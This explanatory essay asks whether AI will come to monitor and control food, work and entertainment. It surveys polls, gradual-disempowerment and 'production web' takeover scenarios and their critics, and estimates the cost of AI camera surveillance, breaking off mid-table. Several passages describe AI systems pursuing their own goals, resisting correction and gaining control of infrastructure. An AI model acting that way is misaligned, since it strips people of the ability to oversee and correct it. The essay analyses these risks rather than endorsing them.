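# Will AI monitor and control everyday life? What running food, work and entertainment would require

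## What does the claim say, and how widely is it feared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise have to think about, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or forecasting how much milk a shop will sell on Saturday. The best-known kind is the chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. About half of US adults use one and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About a third have a smart speaker at home, and smaller shares have a doorbell or thermostat with AI features.

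A fear much older than the software exists alongside this use. People fear that AI will eventually monitor everyone and run the systems they depend on, deciding what they eat, what work they do and what they watch. They usually state this as one claim, but it combines several, which differ a lot in how likely they are and in what evidence is relevant to each.

### Watching, deciding and controlling

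Monitoring means collecting and interpreting information about what people do. It does not by itself change what they can do. Control means deciding what people can get or do, in a way they cannot easily refuse, appeal or reverse.

A supermarket that holds years of a household's weekly online orders can infer a great deal from them, such as a new baby, a diet, or a month when money ran short. This is monitoring, and it may well be objectionable, but the household can still buy what it likes. It would be under control if it had to get its food with a benefit card that works only for items a program approves, at the only shop within reach, with nobody to complain to. That control could involve very little monitoring, since a fixed list of banned goods requires no information about anyone. Monitoring and control often occur together, because whoever enforces a rule wants to know who breaks it.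 Still, evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and arguments about AI constantly switch between them.

A further distinction concerns how much of a task people hand over. Delegation comes in three degrees:

- Advising: a program proposes a shopping list, and a person reads it, strikes out the fennel and places the order.
- Deciding: the program settles the list, and the person just orders and pays for whatever is on it.
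- Acting: the program places the order and pays. Software of this kind is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal and does not only answer questions.

In practice, the line between advising, deciding and acting is not always clear. If someone has accepted an AI's proposed shopping list unchanged for two years, the AI is in effect deciding what they buy, even if it is nominally an adviser. An agent that types in a handwritten list acts but decides almost nothing. Even full delegation is a convenience rather than control as long as the household can easily cancel the order, change shops or go back to writing its own list. But advice alone can come close to control if a landlord or an employer punishes people who ignore it.

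### Where the idea comes from

E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops" is the classic version of this fear. Its characters live alone in underground cells and press buttons to get food, music, baths and conversation, all supplied by a single worldwide Machine. Earlier generations built the Machine for their comfort, and their descendants, though never conquered, have lost the strength and knowledge to live without it. No one alive understands it as a whole. When the music falters and the bathwater starts to stink, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually the Machine stops and, though no one meant them harm, they die because they have nothing to fall back on.

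A more fully argued version reached a wide readership in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy quoted a long passage that he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the argument deserved an answer. The argument is roughly that as machines get better at making decisions, people will let them make more, because the results are better than those of human decisions. Eventually the systems that keep society running become so complex that no human could take the decisions back, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This could happen without machines seizing power or people surrendering it on purpose. Kaczynski also described a second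 possibility, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and, through them, of everyone else.

The move from the second step to the third needs the most scrutiny. Better results explain why a household would hand over its grocery order, but not why the shops, skills and habits for doing otherwise would disappear. These can disappear (few people in a modern city could feed themselves without supermarkets), but each case needs its own evidence, and the passage contains none.

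By the 2010s the worry had spread from essays to surveys of experts. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina began asking technologists, academics and business people to write about what AI would do to ordinary life. In the 2018 round, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, loss of control over one's life was among the five concerns that respondents raised most often, along with surveillance, job losses, fading skills and exposure to cybercrime. One respondent, the writer Baratunde Thurston, predicted that by 2030 an algorithm would choose people's breakfast, morning workout and route to work, maximising efficiency in a narrow sense and probably the provider's profit as well. He added that he did not want this future.

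By the definitions above, Thurston was describing a high degree of delegation, because nothing in his answer would prevent people from choosing a different breakfast. Other respondents saw both help and harm in such cases. Bart Knijnenburg, a computer scientist at Clemson University, wanted recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees) to support people's decisions and objected that many replace those decisions. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, expected AI to enhance people's abilities and diminish their autonomy at the same time. He also thought that people could comfortably leave some decisions to an algorithm.

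A later Pew and Elon round, "The Future of Human Agency" (2023), asked experts directly whether, by 2035, designers would build smart machines, bots and systems so that humans could easily be in control of most decisions made with their help. Of 540 experts, 56% said no and 44% said yes. Those percentages describe only the people who answered, although people have since repeated the 56% as a measure of what experts in general believe. The organisers chose whom to invite, and only some of those invited responded, so a different invitation list could easily have produced a different majority. The canvassings are useful for the reasons respondents gave for their answers.

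### Three different fears

Those reasons point to at least three futures, which have little in common beyond the machines.

In one version of the claim, AI pursues its own goals. Robert Epstein, a psychologist who answered the 2018 canvassing, expected AIs by 2030 to have some kind of sentience and varying degrees of control over communications, finance, transport, power grids and weapons. He wrote that people would have no way to dislodge them, and that the AIs would decide whether to help, ignore or destroy humanity. In the case of groceries, the ordering system would have a goal that nobody meant to give it, fill the basket to suit that goal, and resist correction.

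In another future, owners or governments rule through AI. David Banks of the Social Science Research Council expected AI to be very useful to a small professional class and a means "to monitor and control everyone else", but he did not say who would do this. Nathalie Marechal, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Southern California, feared that an infrastructure for total social control would emerge unless somebody reined in both governments and companies. In this future, the ordering system does what its owner wants. The owner might be a retailer that pushes its most profitable goods, or a ministry that cuts off food to people it dislikes.

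The remaining possibility is a system that nobody steers. João Pedro Taveira, a Portuguese engineer, thought that people would lose several degrees of freedom and might realise it too late. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, published a November 2023 essay by a contributor to a separate Elon canvassing. The contributor doubted that AI would ever be as broadly capable as a human being, and thought such AI unnecessary for our defeat: "A daily swarm of brainless Artificial Specific Intelligences will suffice." In the essay, fridges and heaters recite shopping lists between advertisements. In such a world, the household's ordering agent, the shop's pricing software, the supplier's forecasts and the insurer's health score each do a sensible job for whoever bought them, but together they produce a diet that no one chose or can change. Researchers call the large-scale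 form of this "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

Forster's story and the main scenario in the passage Joy quoted describe a system that nobody steers. The passage's second scenario describes an elite ruling through AI.

The three fears should be kept separate because a remedy for one can worsen another. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of machines with their own goals, but it would also give a would-be ruler the tool he needs. Splitting one giant AI company into twenty would make it harder to rule through AI, but twenty competing firms may automate faster than a monopoly, which would add to the third fear, a system that nobody steers. An agent that disobeys its instructions in a test is relevant to the first fear and a city's camera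 network to the second, but neither is much help in assessing the third.

These fears overlap. Dan Buehrer, a retired computer scientist, told the 2018 canvassing that he expected totalitarian states, and eventually socially intelligent machines, to control all individuals. In his forecast, one fear turns into the other over time, and that sequence is not absurd.

### What would have to be true

For AI to monitor and control everyday life in anything like the full sense, six conditions would have to hold.

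1. Observation. The system needs information about what people do, and about nearly everybody. For groceries this costs almost nothing, since the order is itself the record. A conversation in the kitchen is another matter.
2. Competence. It has to do the job well enough week after week, including the week when a flood closes the road to the warehouse.
3. Physical means. Software that can order a cabbage cannot lift one. People or machines have to grow, pack and drive the food, and they have to respond to the system's instructions.
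4. Authority. Law, contract or settled habit has to let the system's decision stand. A supermarket may decline a sale, but it has no power to forbid a household to shop elsewhere.
5. Dependence without a fallback. A fallback is the people, skills and equipment that allow an institution to go on without the AI system. Forster's characters had lost theirs.
6. A failure of verification. Verification means establishing, by evidence that does not rest on the operator's word, what a system does and whose ends it serves. Outsiders who can do this have a chance to catch a bad system and correct it. The fear requires a world in which they can't, or in which they find out and are unable to act.

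How hard each condition is to meet depends on which fear we mean. A government that rules through AI already has authority and police officers to do the physical work. An AI with its own goals would have to acquire both. A system that nobody steers has no hidden purpose for inspectors to find, so they would have to trace the combined effect of many harmless-looking programs.

The six conditions are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities. If they were independent and each had an even chance, all six would hold together one time in 64, or under 2%. But people are inclined to delegate to competent software, and delegation erodes the skills they would otherwise fall back on, so progress on one condition can bring progress on others. In public debate, people more often make the opposite mistake of showing that one condition holds, usually observation, and assuming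 the rest. Nor do all six have to hold everywhere at once. Entertainment doesn't need lorries, so it could move much closer to AI monitoring and control while food stayed where it is.

### What people say they are afraid of

Pollsters have seldom asked about this outcome, so no poll gives a clear figure for how many people fear it. They have asked about related worries, which are common.

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans about their fears since 2014. In the 2026 edition, with over 1,200 respondents, 51.9% feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would hurt the economy, as Popular Science reported in October. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that these fears ranked third and seventh. The survey's margin of error, 3.79 percentage points, is too large to reliably order the fears from third to tenth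 place. Popular Science also wrongly described 2026 as the first year Chapman asked about AI. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce.

British fears focus even more on jobs. King's College London found that 41% of the public are afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In the same research, 57% expected widespread unemployment and one in five expected civil unrest.

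Such numbers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys that drew their respondents at random, unlike the many online polls that anyone can join. Where a survey offered a middle answer, many people chose it, and the share of enthusiasts shrank. But in all five, more Americans took a negative view of AI than a positive one. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though a person can be somewhat concerned about a threat without expecting it to happen.

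Pew asks the survey question closest to everyday life, which is how people feel about the increased use of AI "in daily life". Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has barely changed since, although concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. Even this question measures only a general feeling, so someone who dislikes customer service chatbots gives the same answer as someone who dreads a machine dictatorship.

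People outside the West are generally more optimistic about AI. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for a study with Microsoft, and Diego-Rosell (2026) concluded in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern. On average, 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to Cave, in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. Gallup asked about each feeling separately, and the totals imply that at least 13% of respondents, on average, reported both positive and negative feelings. Negative feelings were more common than positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Among people who had heard of AI, 74% of Americans were worried, compared with 67% in the Netherlands and 63% in the United Kingdom, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura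 dell'AI, ma la usano*.

Five days before Gallup, Pew had published its own survey of 37 countries under a much gloomier headline, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported pessimism about employment and inequality. The two surveys are compatible, since people can be curious about a tool and also expect it to put their neighbour out of work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the same mixture worldwide. In 2025, 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and 52% felt nervous about them, both up on the year before.

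Familiarity with AI seems to calm people, though the pattern is uneven. In Gallup's US sample, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried AI. Gallup cannot tell whether using AI reduces worry or worried people avoid using it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Diego-Rosell calling causality the biggest unanswered question.

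It is also somewhat unclear what respondents mean by "AI". Before the survey, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) reports that participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. The systems they left out are the most likely to affect people's food supply or working hours, so a poll on "AI" can miss the systems this fear is about. One South African participant did raise monitoring unprompted, saying that AI would kill people because it knew how they thought, knew their weaknesses and held their personal information.

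A few survey items come closer to the claim. In Chapman's 2025 list, 50.7% feared corporate tracking of personal data, slightly more than feared AI replacing workers, and in 2026 Americans were more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees. On dependence, a second-hand report from Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, says that 56% of nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed by the AI company Anthropic named cognitive dependency as a fear and 64% named job loss. The top fear on Chapman's list, as in most years, was corrupt government officials, at 61.1%. This may suggest that people using AI to rule would worry Americans at least as much as AI with goals of its own, though Chapman did not ask respondents to compare the two.

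Widespread fear of this outcome is not evidence that it will happen, because survey respondents have no special knowledge of what software will be able to do in ten years or who will own it. Confidence in AI is not evidence of good results either. In Gallup's survey, 93% of people in China thought AI would help their country, and 36% of Americans thought it would help theirs. AI's effects may differ between the two countries, but such a wide gap probably has more to do with how people see their governments, employers and prospects than with what they know about AI.

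## How could small steps of delegation end in a loss of human control?

The fear of a system that nobody controls has the most carefully worked-out argument behind it, and that argument doesn't depend on a rebellious machine or a tyrant. Jan Kulveit and colleagues presented it in a January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the common assumption that governments, companies and cultures do at least roughly what people want, and ask what keeps them doing so.

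People keep institutions in check partly through explicit control, such as voting out a government or no longer buying from a shop. Institutions also need human labour and thought, which limits how badly they can treat the people who supply it. A government needs taxpayers and clerks. An army needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A company needs staff, who could leave, and customers with wages to spend. This need has worked as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one, and it lasts only as long as people remain the cheapest or only way to get things done.

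Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions today serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and buy, and partly because institutions need their labour and thought.
2. AI will become able to do most of that work, more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and states to hand the work over, including those that would rather not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will gradually stop serving them, and votes and purchases will not be enough to prevent it.
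5. Losing influence in one domain speeds up the loss in the others.
6. Resistance will come too late or be too weak, and eventually nobody will be able to undo the change.

Anyone who accepts all six premises has to accept that people will permanently lose control of the systems they depend on. The premise about AI's abilities is a forecast, and those who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to come true slowly, if at all. Even if it does come true, the other five premises still need a lot of support.

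### Would institutions still serve people they didn't need?

Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example is a state funded by taxes on AI profits. If a hypothetical country gets 70% of its revenue from wages and what wage earners spend, a collapse of its schools will shrink that revenue some 15 years later, so even a cynical finance minister wants decent schools. If AI companies come to do most of the work and supply 90% of the revenue, bad schools will hardly affect the budget, while a quarrel with the companies could wreck it. The same minister will then have more financial reason to look after the companies than the citizens.

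Oil states are the nearest existing parallel. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil money, pay their citizens generous benefits and give them little say in government. This is close to what the argument predicts, and it shows that people can live comfortably with little political power. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so democracy can survive a government's partial financial independence from its taxpayers, at least where it was strong to begin with. A fully automated state, unlike Norway, would not need its citizens to staff its hospitals, ministries and army.

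Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them because pensioners vote, younger relatives care about them, and most workers expect to be old one day. None of these reasons depends on needing pensioners' labour. Proponents can reply that these countries still need everyone else's labour, and that no country has yet tried to keep its promises to a population whose labour it didn't need at all. This is true, but it also means that history can't settle the matter in the proponents' favour. The premise holds as a tendency, since one reason for serving people gets weaker when institutions need them less, but it is much less clear that the other reasons would fail.

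In the economy, people could lose control by losing their wages. Companies make what sells, and most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. If AI takes over the work, companies will produce for those who still have money, mainly owners, governments and other companies. A supermarket would still try to please its customers, but many households would have too little money for it to cater to them. People with shares, savings or a state income would be better off, but their influence would depend on courts and tax offices continuing to honour their claims.

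Until recently, a song or a political idea could spread only if people made it, liked it and repeated it, which put some limit on how much a widespread idea could harm them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-generated material to change this because there will be so much of it and because its makers can tune it to human weaknesses. Still, the need for people seems likely to last longest in culture. One AI system can write a song and another can recommend it, but people still have to listen if listening is what brings in the money. That gives the audience some power, though a company can treat a valuable audience badly.

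Kulveit and colleagues doubt that any one of these domains could correct failures in the others, because they all affect each other. Suppose automation cuts wages and people turn to the state for help. They have less money for political campaigns and can no longer threaten to strike, while the companies opposing them have more money and supply the state's tax revenue. If voters also get their news and much of their companionship from AI products, they may not agree that anything is wrong. A government that depends on those companies then writes rules that favour further automation, and wages fall again.

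The links between domains are real, but they can spread improvements as well as harm. In nineteenth-century Britain, workers who gained the vote used it to change labour law, so political gains led to economic ones. A state with healthy elections could likewise tax AI profits and distribute the proceeds before workers lost their bargaining power. The premise that domains are linked is therefore a reason to expect change to spread, whether for better or worse.

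### Why would anybody go along with it?

People could presumably just decline to automate the things they care about. The standard answer is that competition punishes whoever declines.

Critch, an AI safety researcher, told a story about this several years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. In Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, technology companies start to sell software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and firms that hold back fall behind. Before long, mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities are trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is difficult to prove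 in court that anyone has been harmed, and the firms' own board members can't tell whether the firms serve humanity or just appease it. Eventually this "production web" uses up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story in three versions that all end the same way. In one, management software comes first, and in another, engineering software does. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then boom, and stricter ones give way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep walking and the stray catches up. Similarly, persuading one company to stop would do little to stop the others.

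This is familiar on a small scale. Suppose that two supermarket chains each employ people to decide how much milk, bread and fruit to order. One chain gives the job to software, throws away less food and cuts its prices by 1%. Managers at the other chain like their buyers, who know the dairy farmers by name, but they are losing shoppers, so they adopt the software too. Both chains can make this change without anyone believing that software ought to run the milk supply. Ten years later, perhaps no one at either company knows how to do the ordering by hand.

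How widely this applies depends on the rules that competitors share. Airlines work hard to cut fuel costs, but a large airline can't undercut its rivals by flying passengers with a single pilot, because the rule requiring two applies to all of them. Critch's third version addresses this objection, since countries compete as well as companies. But a country that dropped the rule would not gain the right to land single-pilot flights everywhere else. If a market or an airport is valuable enough, whoever controls access to it can impose strict rules on outsiders. Competition is a strong reason to expect delegation in ordinary business, but a weaker one where governments are willing to set a common minimum standard and can detect cheating.

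It may also work more slowly than the story suggests. Critch's companies win because they reinvest everything, while people spend some of their wealth on living. One reader replied that a small difference in saving takes a very long time to matter. Suppose that the rest of the economy reinvests 99% of its returns and a household reinvests 95%, at the same rate of return. By the time everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the household's has grown about 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95/0.99)), so its share of the total has shrunk by less than a third. This illustration assumes that the household owns something, which many households don't, and that its property rights survive 10,000-fold growth. Competition would impoverish people who own a share of the machines only if something happened to their ownership first.

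It is also unclear why the whole web would stop serving humans if each AI system obeys its company and each company has human owners. Critch answered in 2021 that the companies' real objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practice in the early days. But that explanation relies partly on machines having their own goals, whereas the original argument was that a system nobody steers would be dangerous even if every machine in it did as it was told.

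### The industries that could do without us

Critch (2024), *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, describes another way this could happen, called "industrial dehumanization". Industries automate until the ones that can run without people can together sustain a whole economy with no human workers or customers. The sectors in Critch's earlier story fit this description fairly well. Builders need materials and electricity, power companies need buildings and equipment, and manufacturers can supply both with machines, so the cycle doesn't depend on people consuming anything.

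In this scenario, humans can lose control even if the AI systems obey perfectly, because some of the people giving the orders don't mind that outcome. Critch uses the word "successionism" for accepting that machines will replace humanity, and he expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process while it makes them more powerful. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, which are weaker evidence than a survey would be.

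As a defence, Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve humans and whose products machines don't need, chiefly healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries make money only if people are alive and able to pay, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for both. Critch wants humanity to achieve "regulatory capture", a term economists normally use as a criticism when an industry bends its regulators to its own interests.

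The list includes food and entertainment, which are among the things people dread AI running, but Critch does not want to keep AI out of them. His own company uses AI tools to collect patients' medical records and help them prepare for appointments. He worries about growth in the part of the economy that has no human customers, even if grocery shops use few AI systems. On this view, a fully automated bakery that depends on people buying bread is less alarming than a fully automated mine that sells only to robot factories.

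Critch gave a 35% probability that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He put a further 50% on extinction through industrial dehumanization, for a total of 85%. He thinks humanity has a 65% chance of surviving the first danger, which implies a 77% chance that, if it does, the slower process will kill everyone anyway. These figures are one person's judgements and aren't based on a calculation.

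One commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* objected that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would also be advanced enough to kill them much faster, by accident or on purpose, so loss of control would come first. Critch agreed about extinctions within the next decade, but the slow process he describes runs until 2050. Another commenter thought machines' ability to scale would quickly make any human-specific industry tiny and easy to ignore. A hospital sector can grow only as fast as its supply of patients and money, while a machine sector can keep building more of itself, so investment would tend to flow to the machines, followed by lobbying power.

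A reader asked Critch whether he had a model of how humans would keep capturing regulators with no economic, political or military power behind them. He said no, and that humans must, almost by definition, keep some such power to avoid extinction. This seems right, but it means the plan depends on much the same power it is meant to protect. On the most charitable reading, people should use their influence early, while hospitals and farms still matter to the economy, to obtain rules that will be hard to repeal. Another commenter said that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. If so, the hard part is getting them to notice the danger and agree on a response, which is a more hopeful situation than having no allies.

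Critch's conclusion about extinction depends on a closed machine economy, in which businesses such as mines no longer sell to humans. Losing control of everyday life would take much less, since a household can become powerless long before that happens.

### Collapse or smooth running

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account is often grouped with Kulveit and colleagues' paper from the same year, but it describes a different kind of failure. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises her scenario as five sets of harms that build up together: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security and to people's grasp of the facts, surveillance with a loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Although each is less severe than a sudden catastrophe, together they wear down society's ability to absorb shocks, until a chain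 of events that society might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh describes systems that break, while Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that may run well but for somebody else's benefit or nobody's. In the first case, scams and cyberattacks have already made people distrust the system that orders their food, and then a large attack leaves the shelves empty. In the second, the delivery arrives on time every week, but the household has no way to change what is in it. Someone who watched only for breakdowns would miss the second problem, because reliable service would look like good news. Backup systems would help against collapse, but they would do much less about a loss of influence if the same unaccountable operator ran them.

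### What would push back?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both scenarios leave out half of how societies work. They include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next one easier. The opposite kind counteracts a change, as when a thermostat runs the heater less as the room gets hotter. Jedlička expects societies to have plenty of this second kind, because people notice what is happening to them, give it a meaning, organise and fight, and so change how technology develops.

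He has several such mechanisms in mind. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. If workers blame AI for layoffs, the political effect is much the same even if bad management was the true cause. Such beliefs then turn into movements. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Psychologists also find that people often try to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away, a response called reactance. A household assistant that gave too many orders about diet might provoke it.

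Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss, but the United States, the European Union and China have different laws, welfare systems and politics, and AI is already spreading through them at different speeds. Small decisions can also have long effects. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute over incompatible railway widths that engineering alone had not resolved. He therefore expects many branching paths, some of which reverse. If enough people come to expect that AI will take over, they may even stop it. Jedlička calls this kind of rupture a "social singularity", which the expectation of very advanced AI causes before the AI arrives, and perhaps instead of it.

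This is a good criticism of anyone who presents gradual disempowerment as the default future. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss ways to slow or avert the process, and they mention revolt, but Jedlička says they treat revolt as peripheral and assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it. In their scenario, a large part of the population becomes useless to the economy and more or less puts up with it, which would itself be remarkable.

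But conflict does not always correct the problem that caused it. The machine-breakers of 1811 lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the army moved in, and the looms stayed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of these revolts was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. A society may fight bitterly over AI and still end up with less human control than before, especially if one side has better machines.

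A stronger reply from proponents is that protesters have power because they are needed. The screenwriters' strike had leverage because studios needed scripts. Workers in the industrial age won shorter hours and safer factories when factories could not run without them. Even an uprising often succeeds when soldiers decide not to shoot. Proponents expect people to stop being needed, so these successes cannot establish that resistance would work in a world that no longer runs on human labour.

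Some leverage doesn't depend on having a job. Voting takes no skill that a machine could make obsolete, and courts can enforce a constitution whether or not the plaintiff works. People who own land, shares or a controlling vote in a company also keep some influence without working. If workers mobilise early, when AI has replaced a tenth of them, the other nine-tenths can still strike and may win rules that last. The proponents' answer is strongest against resistance that starts only after most of the work has gone. Jedlička's evidence, from writers' contracts to hunger strikes against AI companies, suggests that some people are already resisting. Nobody knows whether there are enough of them, and he doesn't claim to. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that humans could lose control permanently even under peaceful coexistence.

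### Did institutions serve people in the first place?

Other critics object that Kulveit and colleagues start by describing today's institutions as fairly well aligned with human preferences, when schools, news media and governments may already have drifted far from the people they are meant to serve. These critics often cite a 2014 study of the United States by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. Gilens and Page found that, after accounting for the wishes of economic elites and organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Other political scientists dispute how much this shows, partly because rich and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want whether or not they influenced the decision.

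If the objection is right, gradual disempowerment is less novel but no less dangerous. AI would have less influence to take away, and lobbying, media ownership or bad schooling would share the blame. But the thermostats Jedlička relies on would already be faulty. A public that struggles to follow what its government does, and a government that rarely responds, are poorly placed to notice and reverse a slow loss of control. Dependence on AI could then take hold faster than in a healthy society.

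Kulveit and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this objection. Their argument works as long as institutions serve people to some degree, and do so partly because they need people's labour. A food company that sells unhealthy snacks still has to sell something people will buy, and still has to pay its lorry drivers. This premise is hard to deny, and a footnote makes clear that they are not calling existing institutions just or claiming that they fully satisfy people's wishes. But the objection does weaken the impression that humanity is about to lose secure control, since some groups have never had much control.

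### Depending on AI and losing control are different things

Most people in rich countries depend nearly completely on their electricity company. They would be in serious trouble after a month without electricity, and they couldn't generate their own. But it would be strange to say that the company rules them, because they have kept a good deal of control over the terms of supply. Regulators can limit the company's prices, voters can replace the politicians who appoint the regulators, and the state can nationalise the company or break it up.

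Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, build this distinction into their definition. They count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. People can keep that influence without supervising each decision or understanding each machine, but they need working institutions through which to set important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. A country that handed its whole food supply to AI would be dependent but not disempowered if it could still change the operator, the rules or the objectives.

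On the gradual route, people first transfer important authority to AI, then lose effective influence over how it uses that authority, and finally lose the means of restoring their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each of these transitions needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not automatically support the next. They also distinguish having little influence now from having little chance of recovering it. An occupied country, for example, may have almost no say in its own affairs and regain its independence five years later. Even a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible, so anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery.

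Much depends on the later stages. The example calculation in this table compares two people who agree that delegation is very likely but disagree about what follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| AI receives authority over most important decisions | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| If so, people lose effective influence over it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| If both, no realistic way back remains | 0.2 | 0.7 |
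| All three | 0.09 | about 0.50 |

Multiplying is legitimate here, even though the stages affect one another, because each probability already assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

More news about delegation would do almost nothing to bring the two people's estimates, 9% and about 50%, closer together. If both became certain that AI will receive the authority, the sceptic would move from 9% to 10% and the pessimist from about 50% to 56%. If the pessimist instead learned that most countries have a working fallback, and cut the last figure from 0.7 to 0.35, the pessimist's total would fall to about 25%.

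Chains like this can also make an outcome look too unlikely. Someone who wants a low estimate can split a story into ten stages and give each a seemingly generous 90%, which produces a total of about 35%. If some of those stages are the same event under different names, the total is too low because it counts the same uncertainty more than once. The table also covers only one route to permanent disempowerment. A sudden catastrophe or a human seizure of power could also lead to it, and each would need its own estimate.

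The last of the six premises has the least support. Neither competition nor a shrinking need for human labour explains why a society that disliked the result could never change it.

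## What would it take to monitor everybody?

Observation, the first of the six conditions, requires more than recording devices, though people often assume it already holds because phones report their location, shops keep receipts, and cameras hang over most car parks. Suppose a woman drives to a pharmacy. For the state to monitor her usefully, something has to record the visit, the state has to get the record, a person or a machine has to interpret it, somebody has to connect it to her name, and an official has to act on it. If any of these steps fails, the visit is at most a few seconds of footage on the shop's recorder, which overwrites itself after a month.

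For a long time, governments could collect more information than they could interpret. In Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a similar problem with far better equipment. Ball writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that after Edward Snowden revealed the agency's mass collection of data, it struggled to find successes to show Congress. The programme had cost billions of dollars and had helped to catch one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terror group.

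Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories for the *Guardian*, thinks that AI has removed this bottleneck and that all-pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. We can at least estimate the budget.

### The price of watching every camera

The best-known estimate comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumes that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a freely available AI model capable of interpreting images looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds. He also assumes that each frame uses 1,000 tokens, the units that such models read and write, and that a million tokens cost $0.10.

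One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame, each camera's footage comes to 3.15 billion tokens a year, which cost about $315 to process. For 100 million cameras, that is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. This is a lot of money, but a large government could afford it.

The result depends heavily on how often the model checks each camera. The last column of this table gives the chance that it sees a person who spends eight seconds in front of one.

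| One frame every | Cost per camera per year | Cost for 100 million cameras | Chance of seeing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
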